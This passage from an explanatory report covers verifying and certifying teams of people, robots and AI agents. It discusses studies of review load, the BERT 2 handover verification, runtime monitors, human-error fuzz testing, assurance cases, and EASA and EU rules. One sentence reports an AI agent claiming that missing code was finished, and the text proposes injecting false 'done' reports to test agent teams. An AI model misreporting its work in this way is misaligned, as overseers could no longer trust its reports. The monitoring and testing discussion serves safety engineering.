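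Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the 11,024 ads on the social network X, where people saw them almost 5 million times. Ads from the two kinds of team did not differ significantly in clicks, cost per click or the time readers spent on the report. Ads with better text got slightly more clicks, but not enough to produce an overall difference between the two kinds of team.

The experiment shows what happens when an agent replaces a human partner. Nobody worked alone and the agent never worked without a person, so the experiment makes none of the three comparisons and doesn't show whether having either partner improved performance.

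People who worked with the agent also sent 56 per cent more messages and made far fewer edits themselves. Human-agent teams that wrote more about the task tended to produce better advertisements, and those that had more friendly conversation tended to produce worse ones. In human pairs, friendly conversation was associated with higher output. Ju and Aral did not assign people to a style of conversation, so more capable participants may have written more about the task. Even so, a designer has little reason to make a drone chat with its operator to build rapport.

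### When output grows faster than review

A 40-minute task can't show how additional work affects the colleagues who have to check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company for 28 months and analysed 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer.

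Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21 to 44 a month. Not all of that increase came from AI, and the company did not randomise who used the tools, so He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Two other methods gave average effects of adopting AI of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual level, although the researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

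The comparison is with people working without AI, and it measures the number of code changes, not their value. The company also paid for unlimited use of the tools, so most other companies should probably expect a smaller effect. Earlier studies that He and colleagues cite range from developers completing isolated tasks 21 to 56 per cent faster to experienced open-source developers working 19 per cent slower.

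The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company filled the gap mainly with automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. On a behavioural measure of trust, this would look like growing confidence in AI-written code. It could equally mean that reviewers had run out of time, a company-wide case of the approval fatigue described in the previous section.

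The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so there was no sudden drop in quality. But this measure includes only faults that someone noticed and fixed by reversing the change. It doesn't cover undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to maintain.

Other studies find similar pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 people, most of whom reported having more pull requests to review. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that developers adopt automated review because of the volume. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed AI-written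 changes less often, with a median gap of 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, so the pattern may depend partly on who uses AI.

If a rescue service increased the number of drones per operator from three to nine, each operator would have three times as many images to review and would increasingly confirm results without checking them. Measures of team performance should therefore include the work of checking, and a fair test would keep the number of reviewers fixed as the output rises.

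### Losing the skill to disagree

The operator can correct the drone only while she is good at the task herself. If her own accuracy falls from 80 to 70 per cent after a few years of mostly accepting its reports, the drone will be right in 79 per cent of their disagreements. She then has to settle more than 79 per cent of them correctly to improve on it, up from 69 per cent. If her accuracy stays at 80 per cent but the drone's rises to 95, that threshold rises to 83 per cent. Both changes may happen at once, because people get less practice as machines improve.

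He and colleagues cite research suggesting that the ability to evaluate and debug AI output remains concentrated among experienced developers, and that sustained reliance on AI can erode it. Their own data can't show whether this happened at the company, because they recorded what developers produced with AI but not what the same people could still do without it. The Procter & Gamble experiment lasted a day and the one with the advertisements lasted 40 minutes, long enough to measure help with a task but not a loss of skill.

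To study skill, researchers would have to test the same people without the machine every few months, for years, and compare them with a group that kept practising unaided. This comparison is getting harder to arrange. By the end of He and colleagues' study, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code, so few developers still worked without AI. Rescue services could still set aside nights when operators search recorded footage with the drones' reports switched off. Nobody yet knows how many of these nights an operator needs to stay skilled enough to notice when the drone is wrong.

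## Verifying and testing a mixed team

A rescue service can measure an operator's accuracy on recorded footage and a drone's accuracy on a test range, but neither test measures how well the two work together. Recorded footage doesn't change when the operator asks for a lower pass, so the test can't show whether the new image would confuse her. Hobbs and colleagues object for a similar reason to testing spacecraft controllers on recorded data, which can't show how a controller's decisions change what happens next. They recommend closed-loop tests, where each action affects the next observation. A closed-loop test of a mixed team includes a person as well as the machine.

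### Why separate checks are not enough

Suppose each of the six members of the river team can be in 20 states, such as "waiting for an answer" or "flying home". An engineer who checks the members one at a time has 6 × 20 = 120 states to examine. The team as a whole has 20⁶ = 64 million combinations, and a seventh member would raise this to 1.28 billion. The team left the 300 metres of bank unsearched because of one such combination, in which drone 2 was flying home while the commander took "assigned" to mean "searched".

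Engineers can make a mixed team easier to verify with contracts, which state what each component assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return. For example, a drone may assume that boat positions are at most 5 seconds old, and the boats' radio system may guarantee this. If every assumption matches another component's guarantee, engineers can check each component against its own contract and draw conclusions about the whole team. Farrell and colleagues describe this approach for an autonomous rover, with a different checking method for each component.

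Contracts work less well for people and for learned components. Nobody can guarantee that an operator will answer correctly within 20 seconds. Engineers train vision software on examples because nobody can completely specify which images show a person. Farrell and colleagues mention a vision system that mistakes a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. Engineers can prove some properties of neural networks, but only for small state spaces and short periods, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

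### A robot hands over a table leg

No single method covers all of this, so engineers combine several. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) applied three methods to the same short task in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*. BERT 2, a humanoid robot with only an upper body, helps a person assemble a table. When the person signals, it picks up a table leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person replies, looks at the leg, takes hold of it and pulls gently. Sensors estimate whether the person's gaze, hand position and pressure are right.

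The safety rule is that if the person is not ready, the robot must not release the leg. In temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, a simplified version is:

> G( not (gaze and hand and pressure) → not release )

G means "always", and the arrow means "if … then". A robot that never let go would satisfy this rule, so the researchers added a second one, with F for "eventually":

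> G( (gaze and hand and pressure) → F release )

They also set two targets for successful handovers, 95 per cent for a factory and 60 per cent for a research laboratory.

The first method was model checking, in which a program examines every state that a simplified model can reach. The model had about 300 lines of code and nine parts, including the person, the robot and each sensor. In the model, the person never lost interest, and each sensor gave a correct reading 95 per cent of the time. The checker calculated a success rate of almost exactly 100 per cent.

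The second method was simulation, which used the robot's real control code, a physics engine, and a simple artificial head and hand. Only 80 of 100 runs succeeded. Most of the failures happened because the robot dropped the leg, an event the formal model could not represent.

For the third method, ten adults worked with the real robot. Eight of them were roboticists, and all practised until they succeeded three times in a row. Each then attempted ten handovers, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. In the other twelve, the robot lost its grip twice, failed to detect the person's pull seven times and misjudged the hand's position three times.

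### What the disagreements revealed

The three results of 100, 80 and 88 per cent couldn't all be right, so the researchers looked for the causes of the differences. The simulator had used default values for properties such as friction, which made the robot drop the leg far too often. In a separate test, the real robot lost its grip in only 3 of 100 attempts. The simulated person had also pulled with at least 5 newtons, whereas some real people pulled too gently for the sensor to detect. The researchers lowered the minimum to 1 newton by trial and error. After these and other corrections, 439 of 500 simulated handovers (87.8 per cent) succeeded.

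The formal model was harder to correct. Even with the measured sensor errors, it gave almost 100 per cent. The researchers had measured how often a sensor failed during a whole handover, but the model applied that rate to each single reading. It took new readings until all three were right or 100 seconds had passed, so a correct reading soon replaced nearly every wrong one. Allowing only one reading per sensor lowered the result to 90.0 per cent. Adding the 2 per cent grip failures and a rare software error lowered it to 88.0 per cent.

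The software error occurred once in the 500 simulations, when the control code crashed because a motion-planning module did not respond in time. It did not occur in the physical trials, which were too few to make such a rare event likely.

The final agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks. The formal model's result is simply the product of four rates that the researchers had measured and entered:

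> 0.929 × 0.969 × 0.980 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The researchers had also tuned the simulator to the same physical trials. Three independent estimates would rarely agree to within 0.2 percentage points, and 88 successes in 100 independent trials are compatible with a true rate from about 80 to 93 per cent. The study therefore supports its conclusion that the robot meets the laboratory target and misses the factory one, but the support comes mainly from the physical trials. The other two methods were most useful while their results differed, because each difference helped the researchers find a specific mistake.

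The table shows the results for some of the requirements after these corrections:

| Requirement | Formal model | Simulation | Physical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The handover succeeds | 88.0% | 439 of 500 | 88 of 100 |
| No release unless the person is ready | 100% | 53 of 53 | never tested |
| Release if the person is ready | 88.0% | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
| The robot starts at restricted speed | not modelled | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
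| The hand moves slowly within 10 cm of the person | not modelled | never tested | 90 of 90 |

The methods also covered different requirements. The formal model contained no speeds or distances, and the simulated person never came within 10 centimetres of the robot, so only the physical trials could test the last requirement.

The safety rule in the second row has a perfect record but almost no evidence behind it. Every participant in the physical trials was ready, so those trials never tested the rule. In the simulation, the program that checked the rule defined "ready" as "the sensors report ready". The simulated person did everything right in all 500 runs, so the 53 cases came from sensor readings, not from a person who was actually unready. In the formal model, the person always went on to look, reach and pull correctly, and the sensors never mistook an unready person for a ready one.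 None of the three methods tested what happens when someone grips the leg but looks away, and a sensor wrongly reports that they are ready. Webster and colleagues deliberately limited the study to trained, cooperative people, and they acknowledge that the physical tests are missing.

A list of passed requirements would hide this gap, so engineers should also report how often each rule was tested and by what kind of behaviour. Farrell and colleagues ask how to be sure that different techniques verify the same property. Here the two techniques checked different properties, because "ready" described the person in the formal model but the sensor readings in the simulation.

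### Monitors that check a running system

A runtime monitor is software that checks a running system against a stated property and raises an alarm or intervenes when the system violates it. The monitor checks only what the system is doing now, so it doesn't need a model of everything the system might do.

Ferrando, Kootbally and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime Verification of the ARIAC competition*, built a runtime monitor for a robotics contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Teams program a gantry robot, which hangs from overhead rails, to collect parts in a simulated warehouse where people also walk about. The score depended only on speed and on delivering the right parts accurately, so a robot could hit a person and still get full marks.

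The monitor compares the distance between robot and person with a minimum from a safety specification for collaborative robots:

> minimum distance = *v*H × (*t*1 + *t*2) + *v*R × *t*1 + *B* + δ

Here *v*H and *v*R are the speeds of the person and the robot, *t*1 is the time needed to detect the person and trigger a stop, *t*2 is the time the robot takes to stop, *B* is its stopping distance and δ is an extra allowance. Ferrando and colleagues set *t*1 to 1 second, *t*2 to 1.5 seconds, *B* to zero and δ to 2.6 metres. If the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves at 1 metre per second, the minimum distance is 1.6 × 2.5 + 1 × 1 + 2.6 = 7.6 metres. A robot that kept this distance in a real warehouse might get little done.

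The values also seem inconsistent. A robot that brakes at a constant rate from 1 metre per second over 1.5 seconds travels another 0.75 metres, so its stopping distance isn't zero. The allowance of 2.6 metres may cover this, but the accuracy of the numbers in a monitor's rule limits how reliable the monitor can be.

The monitor also can't check anything that the system doesn't measure. The competition software sent no messages about speeds or distances, so the researchers had to add a component that published them 100 times a second. That component could read exact positions from the simulation. In a real warehouse, the monitor would depend on cameras or other sensors, and it would raise no alarm if they missed a person behind a shelf. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) describes the same extra step for a simulated rover in a nuclear waste store. The engineers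 turned component contracts into monitors, but first they had to make the running system report every event named in the contracts.

A monitor may also react too late. The one in the competition logged an error when the robot came too close, but it was not built to stop the robot. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026), about the same tool, covers enforcement as well as monitoring. Even with enforcement, the timing depends on which property the monitor checks. If the river team's monitor checked whether a flotation device had landed at least 30 metres from every boat, it could detect a violation only after the drop. It should instead check the conditions for release while it can still keep the device on the drone. For irreversible actions, engineers should generally monitor the conditions beforehand rather than the outcome.

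Monitors can check the assumptions behind earlier proofs and plans. *Assumption Monitoring Using Runtime Verification for UAV Temporal Task Plan Executions* points out that a robot can carry out its plan but silently fail at its task because an assumption about its surroundings or sensors no longer holds. On the river, a monitor could warn the operator that the boat positions are 9 seconds old, so the analysis behind the 100-metre rule no longer applies. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes monitors that detect unexpected surroundings and so show that an earlier verification is no longer valid.

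The monitor itself must also be correct. Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022) warn in *Monitoring ROS2* that errors in a monitoring system can threaten the whole mission. To avoid programming monitors by hand, they write requirements in a restricted form of English and use tools to translate these into temporal logic and then into code. This prevents many programming mistakes, but the tools would still translate a wrong requirement, such as a stopping distance of zero, into code.

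### Testing what happens when people make mistakes

Unlike BERT 2's participants, rescue crews sometimes don't do as they are told, because they are tired or busy, or because they misunderstand the machine. In *HIFuzz*, Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2023) describe one of their own flights, in which a research drone flew through its geofence, a virtual boundary, and climbed to 734 feet, although the legal limit was 400. The pilot of that flight, in spring 2023, was only supposed to supervise, but had not set what the drone should do at the boundary. The pilot had also left the throttle above neutral, lost track of the flight path and intervened too late. Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues argue that blaming the operator for such accidents is short-sighted.

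HIFuzz is a form of fuzz testing, in which a program feeds a system many varied and unexpected inputs to find out which ones make it fail. Here the inputs are human actions. Each test specifies the mission, the wind, who does what with which device, and the state the drone must be in when they do it. In one example with a 20-knot wind, the pilot raises the throttle during take-off and later switches to a different flight mode, and then the mission commander presses the button that sends the drone home. Each of these actions might be harmless alone. A run is invalid if the drone never reaches the state that an action requires, so an incomplete test can't count as a pass.

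The tests proceed through three levels:

1. Software imitates both the people and the drones, so the researchers can run large numbers of tests without danger.
2. Real people carry out a selection of these tests with simulated drones, following prompts from a mobile app. The researchers can now find out whether people understand what the drone is doing.
3. People repeat tests with real drones outdoors, with sun glare and a risk of injury, but only tests that passed the second level and a safety review.

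The first level is necessary because there are many combinations to test here too. With 10 possible actions, 6 flight modes and 5 wind conditions, there are 10 × 10 × 6 × 5 = 3,000 ways to test two actions in a row. At one minute each, the tests take 50 hours, which is easy for a few computers but not for a pilot.

The second level is a human-in-the-loop test bed, where a real person works with a simulated machine. Hobbs and colleagues test spacecraft in a similar way, connecting the real flight processor, and later real sensors and motors, to a simulated spacecraft. In both cases, engineers replace one simulated part at a time, so a new failure probably comes from the real part they just added.

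Chambers and colleagues report that each level revealed weaknesses in their own multi-drone system. The method shows what the system does after a given mistake, but it can't show how often people make that mistake, because the testers prescribe it. An engineer can use the method to decide that the drone needs a default action at the boundary, but not to calculate the probability of an accident. It also covers only mistakes that someone has included in the list of possible actions. Misreading "assigned" as "searched" is harder to include than pressing the wrong button, because the operator doesn't press anything.

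### What carries over to teams of LLM agents

None of these robot studies tested a language model, and Farrell and colleagues mention large language models in their roadmap only when discussing their energy use. Several of the methods should still work for teams of LLM agents, because they assess what a system does regardless of how it decides. The competition monitor, for example, needed no access to the participants' code.

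Contracts carry over best where messages and actions have a fixed form. If an LLM agent coordinates the search, a program could reject its message "area A searched" unless the message includes the area that the images cover, and block an order to a boat crew unless the order refers to the operator's approval. These checks prevent some of the agent's wrong judgements from having consequences, but they don't make its judgement correct.

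Engineers can also check the trace, the record of what the agents wrote and did, against a temporal rule:

> G( promise → F( done or released ) )

Every promise must eventually lead to a finished task or a message that gives the task up. In practice, the rule also needs a deadline, because "eventually" allows an agent to postpone the task forever. In Khatua and colleagues' experiment, an agent reported missing code as finished, and a check of the messages alone would have passed it. To confirm that a task is done, the program has to inspect the software itself, or the images in the river example.

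Free text is harder to check. Engineers can have another language model label the conversations, as Cemri and colleagues did, but its labels are sometimes wrong. If one model both plays the operator and judges whether the team served the operator well, the same problem as with BERT 2's "ready" can return, because the same error about what operators need may affect both roles.

The same LLM team may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so engineers have to repeat each test. If a team completes 20 independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). With 50 runs, the limit is about 6 per cent. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, a team needs 299 runs without a failure. Benchmark success rates can also make a team seem more reliable than it will be in daily use. A team that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has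 only a 59 per cent chance of succeeding five times in a row.

Repetition alone may never produce the rare situations that matter most, so engineers use fault injection to cause them deliberately. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for removing space debris that had 20 requirements. Monitors detected the faults that engineers injected, and the tests also exposed requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation but ran into the limits of the real hardware. For a team of LLM agents, engineers could delete a message, delay it by a minute, or have one agent report "done" without doing anything, then measure how often and how quickly the others notice. They should test false reports as well as missing ones, since a team that handles a silent member well may still believe a member that is wrong.

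### A roadmap in decades

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, by Farrell and colleagues, grew out of a workshop of 30 researchers and practitioners in June 2024 and appeared in June 2026. It compares 11 case studies, including BERT 2 and the warehouse competition, and lists what the field should deliver:

| When | Deliverables |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | Benchmark case studies, standard terminology, scoring rubrics, templates for evidence |
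| In 10 to 20 years | Languages for component contracts, automatic generation of monitors, reusable patterns for assurance cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptable for a stated use), tools that work together |
| After more than 20 years | Systems that monitor and verify themselves, broad acceptance by regulators, certified systems that combine learning with explicit reasoning |

The roadmap's goal for the 2030s is to generate monitors for systems that keep changing after engineers have specified them. This is considerably harder than the monitor generation Perez and colleagues achieved in 2022. But companies already use autonomous systems in teams, so for years engineers will have to assemble evidence without the shared templates.

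Workshop participants also tried to help engineers choose a verification method. One group rated the case studies from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics, such as how open the environment is and how quickly a person would have to take over. An engineer could then look for a method that works well for those characteristics. The group acknowledges that its ratings are subjective, and engineers can't make this comparison until the methods are rated too.

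Farrell and colleagues identify the open problem for BERT 2 as scaling the approach beyond narrowly defined tasks. The formal model of a single handover already had more than 15,000 states, even though the person only had to look, reach and pull. None of the 11 deliverables is a better model of how people behave.

### Valid models of people and changing teams

A simulated person is useful only if it behaves like real people in the situations that matter. BERT 2's simulated person pulled too hard until the researchers corrected it after watching ten people, most of them roboticists who had practised. Even in this group, successes ranged from six to ten out of ten. The researchers found no significant effect of experience, but with only two complete novices they had little chance of detecting one. For the river, a model would have to represent an operator at four in the morning who has seen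 nothing but deer for six hours and then sees an arm. Such moments are too rare to provide much data, and researchers can't ethically recreate the fear of letting someone drown. Tests with actors and sleepless volunteers would help, but nobody has established how closely behaviour in such tests matches behaviour in a real rescue.

Updates can make good evidence obsolete. If the manufacturer replaced the drones' vision software, repeating the BERT 2 study's formal checks would take minutes, and its 500 simulations, at about 69 seconds each, would take less than ten hours on one computer. The trials with people would need new appointments, new training and possibly new ethical approval, so engineers will be tempted to reuse the old trial results and repeat only the checks and simulations.

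Contracts could show when this is safe. If the new software still fulfils the old contract, the evidence about the other members should remain valid. But this works only if the contract includes everything the others rely on, and people rely on things that nobody has written down. For example, the old software may have missed people under branches, and the operator may have learned to check there herself. New software that makes fewer mistakes overall but misses people in pale clothing can meet the same accuracy requirement, but her habit won't catch those mistakes. Replacing the operator causes a similar problem, because the new one hasn't learned to check under branches. Engineers don't yet have a reliable way to work out which tests with people they have to repeat after a change of software or staff.

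## Assurance cases, standards and certification

Once a rescue service has results from proofs, simulations and exercises, somebody has to decide whether they justify flying the drones over people. An assurance case sets out the argument that they do and links each result to the claim it supports, so that a sceptical reader can dispute a particular step. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways have written these arguments, usually called "safety cases", for decades.

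### A small case for the rescue team

"The drones are safe" is too vague to argue for. Suppose the service wants the drones to drop flotation devices. Its top claim could be:

> When the team drops a flotation device, it lands within 30 metres of a boat less than once in 10,000 drops.

The context states the conditions under which the claim must hold. In this case they are one stretch of river, wind below 10 metres per second, trained operators, named software versions, and boats travelling at no more than 8 metres per second. The team's 100-metre rule depends on the boat speed limit. A boat at 12 metres per second could cover 12 × (5 + 3) = 96 metres before the device landed, so the drone would have to keep 126 metres away, and the case would not apply.

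Below the top claim are sub-claims about the members and about what passes between them:

| About | Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | A drone keeps its device unless the approval and the boats' time-stamped positions satisfy the rule. | Formal check of the release code; tests just inside and outside each limit |
| Boat radios | Each boat sends its position and the time every second while it has a link. | Last season's logs |
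| Operator | She refuses a drop if she sees a boat near the target. | Exercises, some at the end of a night shift |
| Coordinating program | It never approves a drop in the operator's place. | Code review |
| Commander | He tells the operator about boats that send no position, such as a volunteer's kayak. | Night exercises with an unannounced kayak |
| Drone and operator | Both take "ready" to mean "above the target", not "no boat nearby". | Operators explain the message in their own words |
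| Boats and drones | Any position that a drone accepts is at most 5 seconds old. | Timing tests with all the boats and drones |

The case must also include an argument that these sub-claims together imply the top claim. If the sub-claim in the last row is true, the calculation behind the 100-metre rule applies, and the device lands at least 36 metres from any boat that reports its position. That leaves 6 metres for position errors.

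The figure of one in 10,000 needs its own support. Showing it with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone would take about 30,000 drops without a failure, which the team could manage only in simulation. The team would then need evidence that the simulated boats and people behave like real ones.

A technician asks how a drone calculates the age of a boat's reported position. It subtracts the time stamp, which comes from the boat's own clock, from the current time. Engineers had set every clock on the morning of the timing tests, but on the river one boat's clock is 8 seconds fast. When that boat's radio link stalls, a drone accepts a position that looks 4 seconds old but is 12 seconds old. The device lands 3 seconds later. At 8 metres per second, the boat may have travelled 8 × (12 + 3) = 120 metres since its report, so the device could hit a boat last reported 100 metres away.

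A doubt like this is a defeater. At first it only undercuts the evidence, because tests with correct clocks can't show what happens with wrong ones. The technician's discovery of the fast clock then shows that the sub-claim in the last row is false. The other sub-claims still hold, since the drone follows its rule and the radio sends its reports, so separate tests of the drone and the radio would not have exposed the problem.

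A drone can detect that the boat's clock is fast because, whenever the link works normally, the boat's reports arrive with timestamps almost 8 seconds in the future. The drone can then withhold its drops until someone corrects the clock. The engineers add this check, repeat the timing tests with clocks deliberately set wrong, and record both the doubt and the answer in the assurance case. If they had found no answer, they would have had to weaken the top claim or give up the drops.

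### York's guidance and the charge of confirmation bias

Researchers at the University of York have published two sets of guidance with argument patterns that engineers can reuse to structure such a case. The first, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments, 2022), covers a whole autonomous system in eight stages. Engineers describe the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios, and define a way of operating that keeps the risk acceptable. They then derive safety requirements, justify the design, and deal with hazardous failures. The last two stages cover what happens when the system leaves its intended context and how engineers verify the system. For Drone 2 in the fog, the seventh stage requires engineers to show that the drone detects that it has left its operating context and responds safely.

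AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems, 2021) covers a machine-learned component, such as the software that finds people in thermal images. Its six stages deal in turn with the component's role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Suppose the drones' safety depends on missing no more than 5 per cent of the people in the water. To follow AMLAS, the developers must argue that the training images represent what the drones will see on the river, including children and people under branches. They must also verify the model on data they didn't use to build it.

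Both sets of guidance mainly cover a single autonomous system or one of its components. Engineers building a team can use them for the rows about drones, but have to add the rows about interactions themselves, using methods like those in the section on requirements.

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, published an influential criticism of safety cases in 2011. She warned that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend towards confirmation bias, looking for evidence that it is safe and overlooking evidence that it isn't. In a hazard analysis, engineers instead start by asking how the system could cause harm.

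The standard example of a flawed safety case is that of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. Those who prepared it had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep such cases but make them shorter and call them "risk cases". Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby gave a more technical reply in 2020 with Assurance 2.0, which requires whoever writes a case to search for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) and record how each was resolved. Defenders can add that a written argument gives outsiders something specific to challenge. For example, the assumption about the clocks is easier to find in a case that states "positions are at most 5 seconds old" than in a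 set of test reports.

However, the quality of a list of defeaters depends on how well people search for them. A company that wants to sell drones can fill its case with doubts it already knows how to answer. The service should therefore assign the search to people who gain nothing from approval, and include someone from the boat crews, who have the most to lose from a bad drop. There is little experimental evidence on how much this helps.

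### The six levels of the European aviation agency

An assurance case is an argument by the people who want to use a system. Certification, as defined in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020), is an independent body's determination that the system complies with regulations. The paper calls this a legal rather than a scientific assessment, and reports that most existing standards covered autonomy barely or not at all. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since developed one of the most detailed schemes for machines that share work with people. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (EASA, 2024) introduced "human-AI teaming" and sets out what the agency expects from applicants, but it is not yet binding.

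The scheme has six levels. The river examples in the table are only illustrations, because EU aviation law normally exempts search and rescue flights by public authorities.

| Level | What the system does | The user's authority | On the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full | Software highlights warm spots in the video |
| 1B | Helps the user decide | Full | The program suggests which bank to search first |
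| 2A: cooperation | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full | A drone flies a search pattern that the operator ordered |
| 2B: collaboration | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | A drone and the operator divide the search between them and revise the division as it goes on |
| 3A | Decides and acts; the user can override it when safety requires | Limited, after an alert | The operator steps in only when a drone raises an alarm |
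| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None | The drones search with nobody watching |

In what EASA calls cooperation (2A), the system helps the user achieve her own goal. Designers fix the division of tasks in advance, and the system tells the user what it decides and does. It doesn't need to share her understanding of the situation, and communication is not a central requirement. In collaboration (2B), the user and the system pursue a shared goal and solve the problem together. The system must be able to share situation awareness and to change strategy and the division of tasks in real time, so communication becomes essential. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot that discusses changes of plan with the pilot in ordinary language.

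EASA concedes that machines don't have situation awareness and uses the term only for convenience. A machine instead has a "situation representation", a stored model of what is going on. For an engineer, the requirement at Level 2B therefore resembles the problem of common ground. If drone 2 correctly records its strip as unsearched but the operator believes the strip is clear, the team doesn't have shared situation awareness.

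Two more terms help to separate levels 2A and 2B. An "allocation scheme" is the set of tasks that designers allow the system to take on, and an "allocation pattern" is the set it has at a given moment. The scheme is fixed at both levels, but at 2B the pattern can change during the operation. A drone might be allowed to search, track and drop, but be assigned only tracking at a given moment. Under EASA's rules, a task can belong to the user or to the system, but not to both at once. In one example, the system manages an aircraft's speed while the pilot manages attitude and trim. This makes clear who is in charge, but it fits badly with the interdependence tables of Johnson and colleagues, where one member performs a task and another supports it, so an engineer would have to list the support as a separate task.

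### Oversight, accountability and the excluded uses

At both forms of Level 2, the user keeps full oversight, can override the system at any time, and remains accountable for the operation. At 2B, the system makes some of the decisions but the user is accountable for all of them, which is reasonable only if the user can follow what the system is doing. The experiments on takeovers showed that a person who has an override may not understand the situation in time to use it. EASA (2026) likewise states, in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

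The river operator could easily move from Level 2 to Level 3 without any change to the software. An example EASA gives of Level 3A is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. An operator with one drone may be able to follow every action, but with three drones and a stream of images to judge, she may in practice respond only to alarms. A service that claims Level 2 should therefore measure how many of the drones' actions she notices.

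A product's level stays fixed during an operation. It reflects the most authority the system can ever have, and the applicant has to assume the higher level when in doubt. A drone that normally waits for orders but can search alone when the operator is busy would count as Level 3 throughout the operation. This differs from adjustable autonomy, where authority moves back and forth. The level is fixed because it determines how much evidence EASA expects before approval. The classification covers only systems that contain machine learning, so a coordinating program built entirely from hand-written rules would not get a level, even if it gave orders to every other member of the team.

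EASA also limits how critical a machine-learned component may be. Aviation engineers give airborne software and hardware a development assurance level based on how severe the effects of a failure could be: A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major), D (minor) or E (no safety effect). At first, EASA will accept components trained by supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, only if they contain no items at levels A or B. The equivalent exclusions for air traffic software are levels 1 and 2 on one scale and 1 to 3 on another. For unsupervised learning, which works without labels, EASA accepts only level D and its equivalents. Human supervision, however good, does not make a learned component acceptable for now if its failure could be catastrophic.

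Within these limits, an applicant must show that the system is no riskier than an equivalent traditional one. EASA expects a description of every user's role and training, the division of tasks, and scenarios in which the system performs badly. It also expects the applicant to involve users in design and testing, and to keep assessing safety after approval. Its concept of "learning assurance" includes many of the same requirements as AMLAS, such as checking that the data are complete and representative and that the model works on data it hasn't seen.

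### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA is turning this guidance into regulation in two steps. On 10 November 2025 it published a first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and only supervised and unsupervised learning. Generative AI is to follow later, so a coordinator built on a large language model does not yet have a route to approval here.

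The second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period for the first proposal had closed in March, and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published the second proposal.

On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds symbolic AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), and explores Level 3 for the first time. EASA's September conference paper also lists a Level 0, for systems that process information without interacting directly with a user or contributing to a decision. In late 2026, applicants have guidance and a proposal, but no final rules.

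### Industrial robots and the AI Act

Standards for industrial robots developed from the more physical concern that a robot arm can crush someone. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard, has one part for robots and another for the workplaces built around them. The 2025 edition includes most of an earlier specification for collaborative robots, but it refers to collaborative *applications* instead because the robot alone doesn't determine the danger. An arm that stops gently when it touches a person is still dangerous if it holds a knife. The standard includes limits on force and methods for keeping a robot at a safe distance, like the one the warehouse monitor uses in the previous section. It gives much less guidance on what BERT 2 should tell a person before it lets go of a table leg.

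The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Where relevant, a machine that changes its own behaviour and works with some autonomy will have to communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they understand, for instance what it is going to do and why. This requirement is close to the predictability that Klein and colleagues asked for in 2004.

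Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system safely.

| Rules | Apply to | Start | What people should be able to do |
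|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their workplaces | Published in 2025; voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Work near a robot without injury |
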